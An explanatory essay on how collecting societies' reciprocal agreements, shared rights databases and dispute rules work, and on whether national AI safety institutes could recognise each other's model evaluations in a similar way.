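# Reciprocal agreements between national bodies as a model for recognising AI evaluations across borders

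## What do collecting societies and AI safety institutes do, and why would either rely on a foreign counterpart?

A collecting society licenses copyright works for many authors and publishers, collects the fees and pays them out. More than a hundred countries have at least one. Since the early twentieth century these societies have signed reciprocal agreements, under which two societies each license the other's works at home and send back the money. A Portuguese songwriter can therefore earn fees from a bar in Tokyo without dealing with anyone in Japan.

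An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models. These institutes are far younger than collecting societies, but their work also crosses borders, since people all over the world can use a model the day a company in California or Beijing releases it. Several governments now test such models, sometimes the same ones. Could their institutes rely on each other's results, much as collecting societies rely on each other's licensing?

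### What a collecting society does

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or refuse the use of their works. A novelist can exercise this right in person, because a novel usually has only a few publishers to negotiate with. This is harder in music, and WIPO's *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights*, an introductory web page from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, uses the example of radio: a songwriter cannot contact every station to agree a fee, and a station cannot ask every songwriter for permission before every song. If 1,000 songwriters and 1,000 stations dealt with each other directly, they would need up to a million contracts, compared with 2,000 if they all dealt with one collecting society.

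WIPO's *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (2022), a handbook with the same title as the web page, traces the first society to work fully in this way to a dispute over a restaurant bill. In 1847 two composers, Paul Henrion and Victor Parizot, and a writer, Ernest Bourget, objected to paying for their seats and meals at the Ambassadeurs, a restaurant on the Champs-Élysées, while its orchestra played their works without paying them. They refused to pay until the owner paid them, and they won in court. But orchestras elsewhere in France were probably playing the same pieces, and the three men could not find and bill them all. Authors and publishers therefore founded a joint body in 1850. It was soon replaced by SACEM, which is still the French society for music.

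A society of this kind monitors where people use its members' works, negotiates tariffs with users, grants licences, collects the fees, and distributes them after deducting its costs. The works it may license are its repertoire. Users benefit too, because they can get permission for many works from one place. Mihály Ficsor, who wrote the handbook, calls collective management a "nearly inevitable" way of exercising rights in most such cases. He is something of an insider, having once run the Hungarian society Artisjus, but it is hard to see what else would have worked for songs in bars and on the radio before the internet.

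All of this work is organised nationally. SACEM knows the cafés and broadcasters of France, and it licenses them under French law. CISAC explains that under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, foreign authors have the same rights in a country as its own nationals. But a composer in Brazil has no practical way to use a right in France, much as Henrion had no practical way to use one in Lyon. CISAC's *Collective Management* lists what one person would have to keep track of worldwide, including users, languages, time zones and distribution channels, and concludes that individual authors cannot do it.

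Delegates from 18 societies founded the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers (CISAC) in Paris in June 1926, when reciprocal agreements were already spreading and the societies wanted a body to coordinate them. CISAC writes the model contract on which the societies base their agreements, along with common rules and data standards, but does not itself license music to cafés. It has 228 members in 111 countries, representing more than five million creators, according to *CISAC 2026 Annual Report Published* (2026), a notice from the Irish music society IMRO. (*CISAC marks 100 years with landmark General Assembly in Paris* (2026), from the German society GEMA, gives 227 members.) Music is the core business, but some members manage rights in film, drama, literature or visual art.

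Schlinger (2026) reports in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* that creators' royalties from collective management reached about €15.5 billion in 2025, 11.3% more than the year before. About half of the increase came from the American Mechanical Licensing Collective, a new member whose figures CISAC counted for the first time. Digital services now bring in more than 45% of music income.

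### What an AI safety institute does

The names of these bodies change often. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute, still abbreviated AISI. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It also began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its present tasks. Work it published before the latest change carries the name CAISI.

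*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes three functions that such bodies could serve: evaluating AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Their approaches vary by country. The American institute signs voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on risks to national security, such as AI assistance with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator that can require information from developers and impose sanctions on them.

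An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. To test hacking skills, for instance, an institute might collect fifty computer-security tasks, give the model the software tools it needs, let it try each task several times and count the successes. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and other effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A model that fails a task with a basic prompt may complete it with better tools and more attempts.

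Such a test produces a score, a finding and a report, which differ in how useful they are to someone in another country. The score might be 31 tasks out of 50. The finding is a claim the testers draw from the scores, in words that a minister can understand. In July 2026, for example, AISI summed up a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by saying that it trailed the leading American models. The report explains how the testers reached their finding. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records what institutes from several countries agree a report should contain: the purpose of the test, a separate description of each evaluation and its elicitation, the uncertainties, and enough about the methods for others to repeat the work. The institutes also want the main findings to be clear to non-specialists. A foreign institute can do very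 little with a score alone, because it cannot tell whether 31 out of 50 reflects the model or the effort that went into testing it.

The institutes' test results have several audiences. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British institute, draws on two years of tests from November 2023 onwards and addresses governments, industry and the public. Developers can use results to fix a weakness before release. Government buyers are also an audience, and NIST lists an agreement under which the American institute supports evaluation when federal agencies procure AI. INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

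A music licence changes what the café owner may lawfully do, but in most countries an evaluation has no legal effect of its own. It matters only if someone with the power to act takes notice of it.

The institutes' international body has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), they founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network" from here on). The United Kingdom coordinates the Network.

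### Why national bodies need each other

Songs and AI models cross borders easily, but collecting societies and AI safety institutes have authority only in their own countries. SACEM, the French collecting society, cannot license a bar in Osaka to play music. The British institute cannot order a company in Beijing to hand over a model for testing, and its finding that a model is dangerous does not bind an official in Nairobi.

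In theory, each body could do everything itself. A collecting society would then need an office in every country where its members' songs are played, and a single bar owner could have to deal with dozens of societies. Working alone is less impractical for the institutes, since ten of them could all test the same model if they had the staff and the developer cooperated, but many don't have the staff. According to the OECD post, publicly funded institutes compete for researchers with very well-funded companies, and not every country can afford to evaluate the latest systems. Even the better-equipped institutes have to choose what to evaluate, and "What should evaluators prioritise?" is one of the questions that the Network's members have left open.

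Developers also have a stake in this. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes partnerships with both the American and British institutes. A firm of that size can manage two such arrangements, but ten would require ten sets of negotiations about access and confidentiality, probably followed by much of the same testing each time. The OECD post raises the possibility that countries might instead divide the work by region or subject.

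Still, some repetition is worthwhile, because a second team may catch a mistake that the first one missed. This is partly why the Network's members want evaluations to be repeatable. The case for relying on foreign results is strongest where a country would otherwise routinely repeat much the same test, or could not run the test at all.

### Four levels of cooperation

Cooperation between national bodies can be divided into four levels, from loosest to closest: exchanging information, joint testing, recognition and a mandate. The levels differ in how much of its own work, and finally of its own authority, each body hands over.

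When bodies only exchange information, each still does its own work and makes its own decisions. The Network does a good deal of this kind of exchange. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first document on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The document is meant for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and improve elicitation step by step, as well as what to log. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about methods but would withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons, because they could help an attacker or leak into the training data of later models.

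In joint testing, several institutes test the same model together or in parallel. UK AISI and CAISI recently did this with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by July 27, after which anyone with enough computing power could run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out before the weights were published. Joint testing saves some effort and lets each institute see how the others work, but it doesn't help a country that has no team to take part.

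Recognition means that a body accepts another's evaluation for its own decision without repeating it. Germany, for example, lets someone who passed a driving test in France drive on its roads without taking another test. AI safety institutes might do something similar. If the Canadian institute had to advise its government about a new model, it could accept the British institute's results on hacking as they stand and spend its own time testing whether the model's safeguards hold up in French. The Canadian institute would still write its own advice, and its government would still decide how to act on it. But Canada would not have checked the hacking results itself, so it would need good reasons to trust the people who produced them.

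A mandate goes further, because one body authorises another to act in its place within an agreed scope and territory. Collecting societies work this way. According to CISAC's *Co-ordination & Co-operation*, each society can authorise the use of any work in the global repertoire within its own territory, provided it passes the royalties to the society that manages the work. Suppose a café in Lyon plays a song by a member of GEMA. The café's licence from SACEM already covers the song. SACEM collects the fee and sends GEMA its share, and GEMA pays the songwriter. GEMA has no contact with the café and no say in whether that particular café gets a licence.

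Collecting societies give each other mandates, but AI safety institutes seem unlikely to do so soon. A mandate would let the British institute, for example, negotiate with a developer on Japan's behalf and commit Japan to the outcome. Governments treat much of the institutes' testing as a matter of national security, and they do not all want the same things from it. NIST's list of tasks for the American institute includes assessing foreign AI systems and representing American interests abroad against what it regards as unnecessary regulation. Other countries are unlikely to choose an institute with those instructions as their agent, and the American government would probably not let a foreign agency act for it. Recognition requires much less, because each country accepts evidence from abroad but still makes its own decision. The realistic question is therefore mainly whether the institutes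 could recognise each other's evaluations.

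## How does a reciprocal agreement between collecting societies work?

A collecting society that gives a foreign society a mandate relies on work it cannot observe. SACEM, the French music society, has no staff monitoring British radio, so it needs PRS, its British counterpart, to charge the stations, record which French songs they play and send the right amount of money to France. PRS needs SACEM to do the same for British songs. The two societies set out these duties in a reciprocal agreement.

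CISAC drew up the first version of its model contract for these agreements in 1936 and has amended it several times, according to the EU General Court in *CISAC v European Commission* (2013). The model is not binding. Two societies fill it in, change it if they wish, and sign their own contract. If 100 societies all dealt directly with one another, they would need 4,950 contracts.

### Mandate and territory

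Under Article 1, each society authorises the other to license its repertoire for public performance. The 2002 edition of WIPO's handbook quotes the definition of that term, which covers live music, records, film soundtracks, radio and television, along with any means "hereafter discovered and put to use" while the contract is in force, so in principle two societies do not need a new contract each time someone invents a new way to play music.

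Until May 1996, the model contract made this mandate exclusive. Once SACEM had given PRS its British rights, no other society could license French songs in Britain. The European Commission read this as barring SACEM too, so a British station that wanted only French songs would still have had to go to PRS.

Article 6(1) leaves a blank for the societies to define the territories where they operate. These territories reflect history as much as geography. *Affiliation Agreements with Foreign Performing Rights Societies* (2020), a list from the Canadian society SOCAN, shows PRS covering Bermuda, the Bahamas and Bahrain, and the Australian society APRA covering the Australian Antarctic Territory. SOCAN reaches Benin's society through SACEM.

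Under Article 6(2), the non-intervention clause, each society promises not to interfere with the other's work in the other's territory. SACEM could not, for example, contact a London station to renegotiate the fee that PRS had agreed. Some societies told the Commission that the clause still left them free to license their own repertoire directly to a foreign user.

The model also restricted which authors a society could admit. Until June 2004, Article 11(2) allowed a society to admit an author who belonged to another society, or who was a national of a country where another society operated, only under certain conditions. A French composer unhappy with SACEM, for example, could not join PRS unless those conditions were met.

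The Commission later challenged the exclusivity and membership clauses under competition law. By then CISAC had taken both out of its model contract, but this did not remove them from contracts societies had already signed. The Commission could not be certain that 17 of the 24 European societies it investigated had fully removed the exclusivity clause from their agreements.

### Equal treatment and records

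Article 3(1), the central clause of the contract, requires each society to enforce the rights of the other's members as it does those of its own, with the same tariffs and the same methods of collecting and distributing money. This applies only within the limits of local law, since a society cannot collect for a right that its country does not give to foreigners. Where local law discriminates against foreign works, the societies still promise to offset this as far as they can when they distribute the money.

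A society can apply the same rules to foreign and domestic works and still send less money abroad. Many societies divide the money using a point system, in which longer works earn more points than shorter ones and "serious" works usually earn more than entertainment works of the same length. Ficsor, the handbook's author, says that societies generally apply the same points to foreign works as to their own. However, a society can give extra points to a category in which its own members write most of the works, such as music based on local folklore.

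A society needs two kinds of information to pay the right people. The first is documentation, which CISAC's *Binding Resolutions Musical Societies* (2018) defines as the essential data for identifying a musical work and administering the rights in it. SACEM has to tell PRS that a song exists, who wrote it and how the writers share the rights. The societies now exchange much of this through common databases.

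The second is a record of what people played. Under Article 7(1), each society must do its utmost to obtain the programmes of all public performances in its territory and base its payments on them. Radio and television stations can usually supply full lists, but bars and hotels rarely can. Paying inspectors to visit every bar every night would use up most of the money a society is meant to distribute. Societies therefore accept what Ficsor calls "rough justice". They take samples, and some collect almost no information from certain kinds of venue and rely on sales charts or radio logs instead.

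A society could also favour its own members through sampling, by sending inspectors more often to places that play local music than to those that play foreign music. Ficsor regards this as a breach of Article 7(1), though a foreign society would have trouble spotting it.

### Deductions, payment and termination

Article 8 allows two deductions from the money a society collects for its foreign counterpart. One covers administrative costs, and it must be reasonable for local conditions and no higher than the percentage the society charges its own members. WIPO's *Introduction to Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (2001) puts these costs at generally around 20–30% of royalties, though some societies fall above or below that range.

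The other deduction is for social and cultural purposes, such as authors' pensions or support for national music, and it may not exceed 10%. A society may take it only if it does not already collect separately for these purposes. In 2001 most societies took it. Some deducted only 2%, 3% or 5%, but 10% was more common. Two societies can also agree on a lower limit or rule out the deduction altogether.

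This second deduction uses money that a foreign composer earned to pay for local composers' pensions. The foreign composer's own society can make the same deduction in return, so the clause is reciprocal too. Whether the exchange is equal depends on how much money flows each way.

Under Article 9(1), a society must pay its counterpart whenever it distributes money to its own members, and at least once a year. The transfer must follow within 90 days, unless something outside the society's control prevents it. The model also provides for sanctions against societies that fall behind. Most societies followed the payment rule in 2001, but WIPO noted that some did not.

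The remaining clauses cover duration, termination and inspection of accounts. Inspection lets a society check whether its counterpart took the agreed deductions and paid the rest. It is less useful for checking whether the counterpart counted the songs properly, because the accounts only show what it recorded.

Societies do end agreements. In a list of its contracts, SACEM (2014) marked its performing-rights agreement with the Brazilian society AMAR as terminated at the end of 2013. An abrupt ending would also be awkward for users, since a radio station's licence might stop covering thousands of songs, which is a good reason for a fixed term and a notice period.

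### A French song on British radio

Suppose a French composer belongs to SACEM, writes her own lyrics and has no publisher. A British radio station plays one of her songs 50 times in a year. All the figures below are invented, including the percentage rates for PRS and SACEM.

The station pays PRS £500,000 for a blanket licence, which lets it play anything in the world repertoire for a year. It broadcasts 250,000 minutes of music in that time. If PRS gives every minute the same value, each is worth £2. The song lasts four minutes, so its 50 plays add up to 200 minutes.

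| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| PRS works out the song's share of the fee | 200 minutes at £2 | £400 |
| PRS deducts its costs | 20% of £400 | −£80 |
| PRS makes the social and cultural deduction | 10% of £400 | −£40 |
| PRS transfers the rest to SACEM | | £280 |
| SACEM deducts its own costs | 5% of £280 | −£14 |
| SACEM pays the composer | | £266 |

The composer receives about two-thirds of what the song earned, and she may wait a long time for it. If PRS distributed money only once a year and then used the full 90 days, SACEM could receive the payment for a song played in January around fifteen months later.

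SACEM has to take several of these figures on trust, beginning with the £500,000 fee. If PRS had bargained harder and obtained £600,000, the song's share would have been £480, but SACEM has no say in that negotiation. The Belgian society Sabam warns its members that foreign societies set their own rates, so they should not expect a foreign use to pay the same as one in Belgium. SACEM still has good reason to trust PRS on the fee, because British composers are paid from it too, and they lose money and complain if PRS negotiates badly.

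If, however, PRS recorded 40 plays instead of 50, the song's share would fall to £320 and SACEM would receive £224. That figure would not look wrong to SACEM, and British members would have no reason to object, because the missing £80 would stay in the pot and go mostly to them. Equal treatment therefore protects foreign authors better where their interests coincide with those of local authors than where one group gains at the other's expense, as with counting, point systems and the social and cultural deduction.

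PRS relies on SACEM as well. It has to trust that the composer wrote the song and that SACEM represents her. If SACEM is wrong, PRS has sold the station a permission it had no right to sell and has sent the money to the wrong person. PRS also cannot see whether SACEM passes on the £266, or how carefully SACEM counts British songs on French radio.

### Why the arrangement held

In its 2008 decision against the European societies, the Commission offered one explanation for why societies that had to take so much on trust did not cheat each other more. The EU General Court later summarised this explanation. For concerts, radio and discotheques, a society needs a local network to monitor what people play. No society has such a network everywhere, so each depends on the others for its members' foreign income, and a society that breaks ranks risks punishment from the rest.

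Suppose SACEM discovered that PRS was undercounting French songs. It could complain and ask to inspect the accounts. If this didn't work, it could threaten to end the agreement. If the agreement ended, British composers would lose their French income, and PRS would lose the right to license SACEM's repertoire. The second loss might hurt more, because stations buy a blanket licence so that they don't have to check who owns each song, and a licence without SACEM's repertoire would be worth much less to them.

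SACEM would suffer the same two losses, so neither side would end an agreement lightly. But the threat of ending it can deter cheating even if it is rarely carried out, because the same societies deal with each other year after year. A society that cheats gains a little now but risks all its future income from that country.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, the Commission was arguing that fear of retaliation kept societies dividing the market along national borders even for online music, where local monitoring mattered less. It was not explaining why they paid each other honestly, and the same dependence that discourages cheating can also discourage a society from leaving a bad arrangement. Second, retaliation only works against a breach the other side can see, such as a late payment, and ten missing plays of a French song are hard to notice.

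### When the exchange is unequal

Under the model contract, each society pays the other whatever the other's repertoire earned, even if it gets much less back.

In another invented example, a small country's society collects £10 million a year for British authors, while PRS collects £1 million for authors from that country. If both societies take the full 10% for social and cultural purposes, the small society keeps £1 million and PRS keeps £100,000. The same clause applies to both sides but leaves the small society £900,000 better off. This may make the agreement easier to accept in a country that imports most of its music.

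The imbalance also affects who would lose more if the agreement ended. British authors would lose £10 million and authors from the small country only £1 million, so on income alone the small society is in the stronger position. But it would lose the right to license British songs, which its country's radio stations probably play all day, whereas British stations could do without the small country's songs.

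Some agreements run in only one direction. Sabam's list of its contracts distinguishes those in which a foreign society represents Sabam from those in which Sabam represents the foreign society. SACEM had a one-way contract with ABRAMUS, another Brazilian society, under which SACEM represented ABRAMUS's repertoire but ABRAMUS did not represent SACEM's. This makes sense in a country with several societies, because a foreign society needs only one of them to act for it.

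Performers' societies took the idea of balance further. They are separate from songwriters' societies because a singer has rights in a recording even if someone else wrote the song. Hoeren, in *Collecting societies and cultural diversity in the music sector*, summarises a study that the European Parliament commissioned in 2009. It found that many European performers' societies had signed reciprocal agreements but had not fully carried them out, mainly because they lacked suitable computer systems and had difficulty reporting to each other. In some of these agreements, the societies waived transfers and each kept the money it collected, on the assumption that the payments in both directions would roughly cancel out.

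A waiver saves a lot of administration, and neither society loses if the totals are equal, but individual performers can still lose badly. A Danish singer who is popular in Spain and unknown in Denmark would get nothing from Spanish radio under a waiver, and the money she earned would go to performers in Spain. It is also hard to know whether the totals are equal if nobody has the systems to measure them.

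### National treatment and material reciprocity

Laws as well as contracts determine what foreigners receive, and lawmakers can choose between two principles. Under national treatment, a country treats foreigners as it treats its own people, however other countries treat its people. Under material reciprocity, it gives foreigners a right only as far as their country gives its people the same right in return. The model contract follows national treatment within the limits of local law, so PRS cannot give French songs a lower tariff in protest at SACEM's tariffs.

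The difference matters most for recorded music and the United States. When an American radio station plays a record over the air, the songwriter is paid but the singer is not. IMPALA, the European association of independent music companies, points out that performers also receive nothing when American shops play their records. In the European Union, a broadcaster or shop pays a single fee for the recording, which the performers and the record producer share.

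When an Irish station plays an American singer's record, national treatment entitles her to the same payment as an Irish singer. Under material reciprocity, she receives nothing, because an American station would pay an Irish singer nothing.

The WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty generally requires national treatment, but a country may opt out of some or all of the right to be paid for broadcasts and public performance. Other countries may then limit payments to that country's nationals. The United States has opted out in part, and several European countries responded by restricting payments to American performers.

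Ireland's restriction led to a court case between two Irish collecting societies, RAAP for performers and PPI for record producers. They disagreed about whether performers from outside the European Economic Area had a right to a share of the fee. The Irish High Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020), which ruled on September 8, 2020 that Ireland could not exclude these performers.

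The court reasoned that the performers' right to payment is intellectual property protected by the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and that the law must provide for any limit on such a right. The EU directive on these payments contains no exception for performers from countries that have opted out. As the European Copyright Society explains, an individual member state therefore cannot rely on the treaty's reciprocity clause to deny them payment. The court did not reject material reciprocity as such, and the EU's legislators could still add an exception. In October 2024 the court applied similar reasoning in *Kwantum v Vitra*, a case about an American-designed chair, and held that member states could not use a reciprocity rule in the Berne Convention to deny the chair copyright protection.

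In response to the RAAP ruling, the Dutch society Sena said that everyone with rights in American recordings would be eligible for a share of licence revenue from the 2021 music year onwards, and that it would have to raise its rates. Ireland took longer, and its new law came into effect on April 29, 2026, more than five years after the judgment, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Change to Irish copyright law following EU court ruling* (2026).

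Much of the European music industry wants the EU to restore material reciprocity. In *Statement 5 year anniversary of the RAAP ruling* (2025), published by the Norwegian artists' union Creo, industry bodies and members of the European Parliament called material reciprocity a long-standing principle of copyright law and blamed the ruling on a technicality. European societies now have to send money to the United States, the largest music market in the world, without getting any back for American radio play. The American government also has less reason to change its law if American performers are paid in Europe regardless.

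However, Europe's restrictions had not persuaded the United States to pay performers for radio play before the ruling, so losing that leverage may not have mattered much. Material reciprocity also puts pressure on a government by withholding money from people, such as American session drummers, who did the same work as their European colleagues and have no real control over their country's copyright law.

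The European Commission issued a call for evidence on the question in July 2022, and its *Synopsis report* covers a further consultation that ran until November 2023. In *Parliamentary question*, a written answer on the Commission's behalf, Virkkunen (2025) said that the evidence showed significant differences in how member states paid foreign performers and producers. When Ireland's new law took effect in April 2026, the Irish minister for enterprise, Peter Burke, still hoped that the Commission would propose legislation "without undue delay".

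## How do the societies exchange data and correct mistakes?

A French composer's right to equal payment is of little use if PRS does not know that a song on the radio is hers. The station usually reports a recording by title and performer, and PRS has to match it to the documentation that SACEM supplies.

Titles and names are not enough to identify songs and people. *Private Copyright Documentation Systems and Practices* (Nuttall, 2011), a study by a CISAC consultant, found more than 10,000 registered works called "I Love You" and 139 different entries for people named Michael Jackson. The societies therefore use shared identification numbers for people and songs, along with a network of databases that shows who owns what.

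### Numbers for people and songs

Everyone who joins a collecting society, whether a songwriter or a publisher, receives an IPI (Interested Parties Information) number. Kempf explains in *What is the IPI number?*, written for members of the Swiss society SUISA, that the record behind the number includes the person's name, date of birth and nationality. It also shows which society manages which of the person's rights, and in which territory. A songwriter with a stage name gets an extra number for it, and a hidden base number links all of a person's names. Bands do not get a number, although their members do.

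SUISA runs the IPI system for CISAC, but each society enters the details of its own members. No society may open a second record for someone who already has one.

Songs have their own code, the International Standard Musical Work Code (ISWC), which consists of the letter T, nine digits and a check digit. ABBA's "Dancing Queen" received the first one, T-000000001-0, in 1995, according to GEMA's *What is an ISWC?* Songwriters cannot assign these codes themselves. CISAC's *ISWC for Collective Management Organisations* explains that only CISAC's members and certain client organisations can become ISWC agencies. A publisher can request codes online if its society gives it access. An agency may assign a code only once it has identified everyone who created the song. If one of the writers belongs to no society, the song gets no code at first, even though it may be among the songs that most need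 one.

The ISWC has two limits that matter for payment. First, it identifies a song but not its owners, and it stays the same when a publisher sells its rights or the copyright expires. Second, it does not identify recordings, which have a separate code called the ISRC. If twenty singers record the same song, there is one ISWC and there should be twenty ISRCs. (AI safety institutes would have a similar problem in telling apart the versions of a model.)

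Because radio stations and streaming services report recordings, the societies need a reliable table that links the two codes. In 2011, Nuttall described such a table as a key goal of the music industry. Fourteen years later, a project to link the codes when a recording comes out had only reached a trial with selected record labels, according to CIAM's *2025 CISAC Annual report* (2025), a summary from the international council of music creators.

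### The shared network

The societies share ownership information through CIS-Net, a network that connects their databases. Some societies run their own database, some share a regional one, and others use a central database that CISAC provides. When PRS looks up a song, a search engine queries all the databases and combines the results. CISAC's *CIS-Net* lists 25 databases with 94.4 million works, and reports 9.7 million searches in 2019. Nuttall counted 42 million works in 2011.

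In this design, SACEM maintains the records of its own members' songs, and PRS can read them. Nuttall considers this more accurate than copying everything into one place, because the society with authority over the data keeps it up to date. But if SACEM enters the wrong composer, PRS, GEMA and every other society that consults the entry may pay the wrong person.

### What a society must do before it pays

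Since June 2011, CISAC has required music societies to follow good practice with these tools. Its *Binding Resolutions for Musical Societies* (2018) requires a society to enter a minimum set of information about each work in its repertoire into CIS-Net and keep it accurate and current. The society must do the same for any work used in its territory, if it has the information. PRS may therefore have to enter information about a French song that British stations play.

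Before it pays, a society must make reasonable efforts to identify the writers and publishers, which it can do by consulting "one or several" of three sources: its own database, documents from its members, and CIS-Net. One source is enough, so if PRS finds the song in its own database, it does not have to check CIS-Net, even though SACEM may have changed its entry in the meantime.

Each society must also publish its distribution rules and methods at least once a year. Other societies must check these before sending questions. SACEM, for example, can see how PRS divides the money from bars without having to ask.

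CISAC's staff check every year when each society last updated its IPI and CIS-Net data and how many works it submitted. These checks measure activity more than accuracy, since a society could submit many works on time but credit them to the wrong writers. CISAC says that it learns of documentation errors mainly through complaints and occasional reviews, and that breaches can lead to sanctions, including fines and expulsion.

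### A song that goes astray

The Binding Resolutions contain four procedures for cases where the data are missing or wrong. Suppose that the French composer from the earlier example writes a new song, "Demain", with a Belgian lyricist who belongs to Sabam. They share the rights equally. A British station plays the song, and after deductions PRS has £280 left for the writers. But SACEM has not registered the song yet, and PRS finds nothing in its own database or in CIS-Net.

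PRS must now add the song to a file of unidentified uses and send the file to the other societies, so they can claim any works they recognise. The Swedish society does this four times a year, according to STIM's *Unidentified performances*. SACEM should recognise "Demain" and claim it. But suppose GEMA claims it first, because a German songwriter has written a different song with the same title. PRS accepts the claim and sends GEMA the £280.

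A few months later the German songwriter asks GEMA why he has suddenly become popular in Britain, and GEMA discovers the mistake. It should return the money to PRS as soon as possible. If GEMA knows that the song is French, it should send a report to both PRS and SACEM, but it should not forward the money to SACEM. Returning the money to PRS is sensible because, if GEMA paid SACEM directly, PRS's records could still link the song to the German songwriter, and the next payment might go to GEMA too.

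If PRS finds the mistake before GEMA does, it debits GEMA £280 in a later distribution and credits the society that should have had the money. If the adjustment is above a certain amount, PRS must also tell GEMA how much it is adjusting and why.

By this time SACEM has registered "Demain", but only with the composer's details. Under the rules for incomplete documentation, PRS can send the whole £280 to SACEM, because it has identified one of the writers as a SACEM member. If it knows the composer's share, it can instead send SACEM £140 for her and wait for information about the other half. The first option gets the money out of Britain sooner, but the lyricist then depends on SACEM to realise that half of it is not the composer's.

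All of this starts with somebody noticing an error. The German songwriter in the example was honest, but he could have said nothing and kept the £280. The French composer may never notice the error, because a song that PRS did not credit to her does not appear on her statement.

### When two societies claim the same share

For each type of right, the shares in a song must add up to 100%. If SACEM registers the composer of "Demain" with 60% and Sabam registers the lyricist with 60%, the total is 120%, and PRS cannot pay both in full.

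PRS for Music's *Rules governing Disputes and Duplicate Claims* (2015) covers conflicting claims to shares in a song between its own members and those of foreign societies with which it has agreements. PRS first asks the new claimant for documents. Once it has them, it suspends payment and asks the existing claimants for theirs. If they also provide documents, the conflict becomes a formal dispute and PRS holds the money for the conflicting shares, which may be all or part of the shares in the song.

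Asking the newcomer first is a useful precaution, since otherwise anyone could freeze a songwriter's income by filing a claim. CIAM's summary describes a rapid increase in fraudulent registrations of works, and CISAC has drawn up best practices for dealing with them.

PRS for Music does not decide who is right in a dispute. In *Ed Sheeran and Sam Chokri Copyright Dispute*, a statement about a case between two songwriters, it said that claimants must settle the matter between themselves or through an external legal process. This keeps PRS neutral between its members, but it can leave a songwriter without income from a song for as long as a lawsuit lasts. Holding back only the contested share of the income limits this harm. The American Mechanical Licensing Collective's policy also allows this, so a third writer whose share nobody questions can still be paid.

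### Money that nobody claims

Some royalties never reach their owners, and a lawsuit against PRS has produced unusually good figures on this. Dave Rowntree, the drummer of the band Blur, brought the case on behalf of British songwriters. It concerns "black box" royalties, the industry's term for money that PRS cannot match to the right songwriter or publisher. The Court of Appeal's *Rowntree v PRS* (2026) notes that PRS prefers the term "unidentified royalties", since nobody accuses it of hiding anything.

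According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *David Alexander de Horne Rowntree v Performing Right Society Limited* (2025), PRS identifies about 90% of works automatically. Its staff match another 2.5% by hand, leaving about 7.5% unidentified. They do not attempt a manual match for sums below £3 (previously £5).

Research is expensive, which helps justify this limit. Nuttall cites a 2011 study in which an automatic match cost as little as €0.02, while having a person choose between two candidates cost €15. A download earned about €0.08 in royalties, so a song needed nearly 190 downloads to pay for one manual match. If PRS spent £15 to find the owner of £3, its other members would have to cover the difference. But giving up the search probably hurts little-known writers most, because their songs earn small sums and are harder to recognise.

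What happens to the money depends on which piece of information is missing:

| What PRS does not know | What it does with the money |
|---|---|
| A writer's bank details | Holds it for three years, after which the writer may lose it |
| Some of a song's writers or publishers | Generally holds it for three years, then divides it among those who have registered a share |
| Which song the station played | Divides it among its members in proportion to their identified royalties |

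Rowntree objects to the last of these rules. Publishers receive part of the unidentified money, but he argues that most of it belongs to songwriters, because there are far more of them and their details are more often wrong. The Tribunal struck out his claim in August 2025, and he took the case to the Court of Appeal. According to PRS's solicitors in Macfarlanes' *Rowntree v PRS*, one of the Tribunal's difficulties was that nobody can work out how much of the money belongs to writers and how much to publishers without knowing which works are involved.

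Errors in the data can also cost foreign authors money. To identify their songs, PRS depends on other societies' records, which Nuttall describes as complex and prone to errors, particularly when publishers change or the title is in another script. If PRS fails to identify a French song, the money may go to its own members, as with the ten missing plays in the earlier example, even if PRS acts in good faith.

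The 7.5% is a share of works, not of money. The share of money is probably smaller, because popular songs are easier to identify and earn more. The two sides disagreed about the amount, and the Tribunal said it could not settle the question. Every society reports to CISAC how much money it has not distributed by the end of the year, but that total is also not a good measure of failure, because it can include money that isn't due yet.

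### The Global Repertoire Database

A single database of all songs could reduce the work of matching records, and the music industry spent about six years trying to build one, the Global Repertoire Database (GRD). The project grew out of a 2008 initiative by Neelie Kroes, a European commissioner. Deloitte, the consultancy that managed the project, described the aim on its page *Global Repertoire Database* as "a single, authoritative view of all songs", for every territory and every kind of use. The working group included Apple's iTunes, Google, the publishers EMI and Universal, and several collecting societies, including PRS and SACEM.

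Under the plan, writers and publishers would have registered a song once, in one place, instead of with several societies as under CIS-Net. Licensing staff would also have seen conflicting claims early. The database would not have decided who owned a song. One of the organisers said that it would refer disputes back to the rights owners, according to MusicRow's *Global Repertoire Database at MIDEM* (2013), a report from a music trade fair. At that point the organisers expected the GRD to open in 2014.

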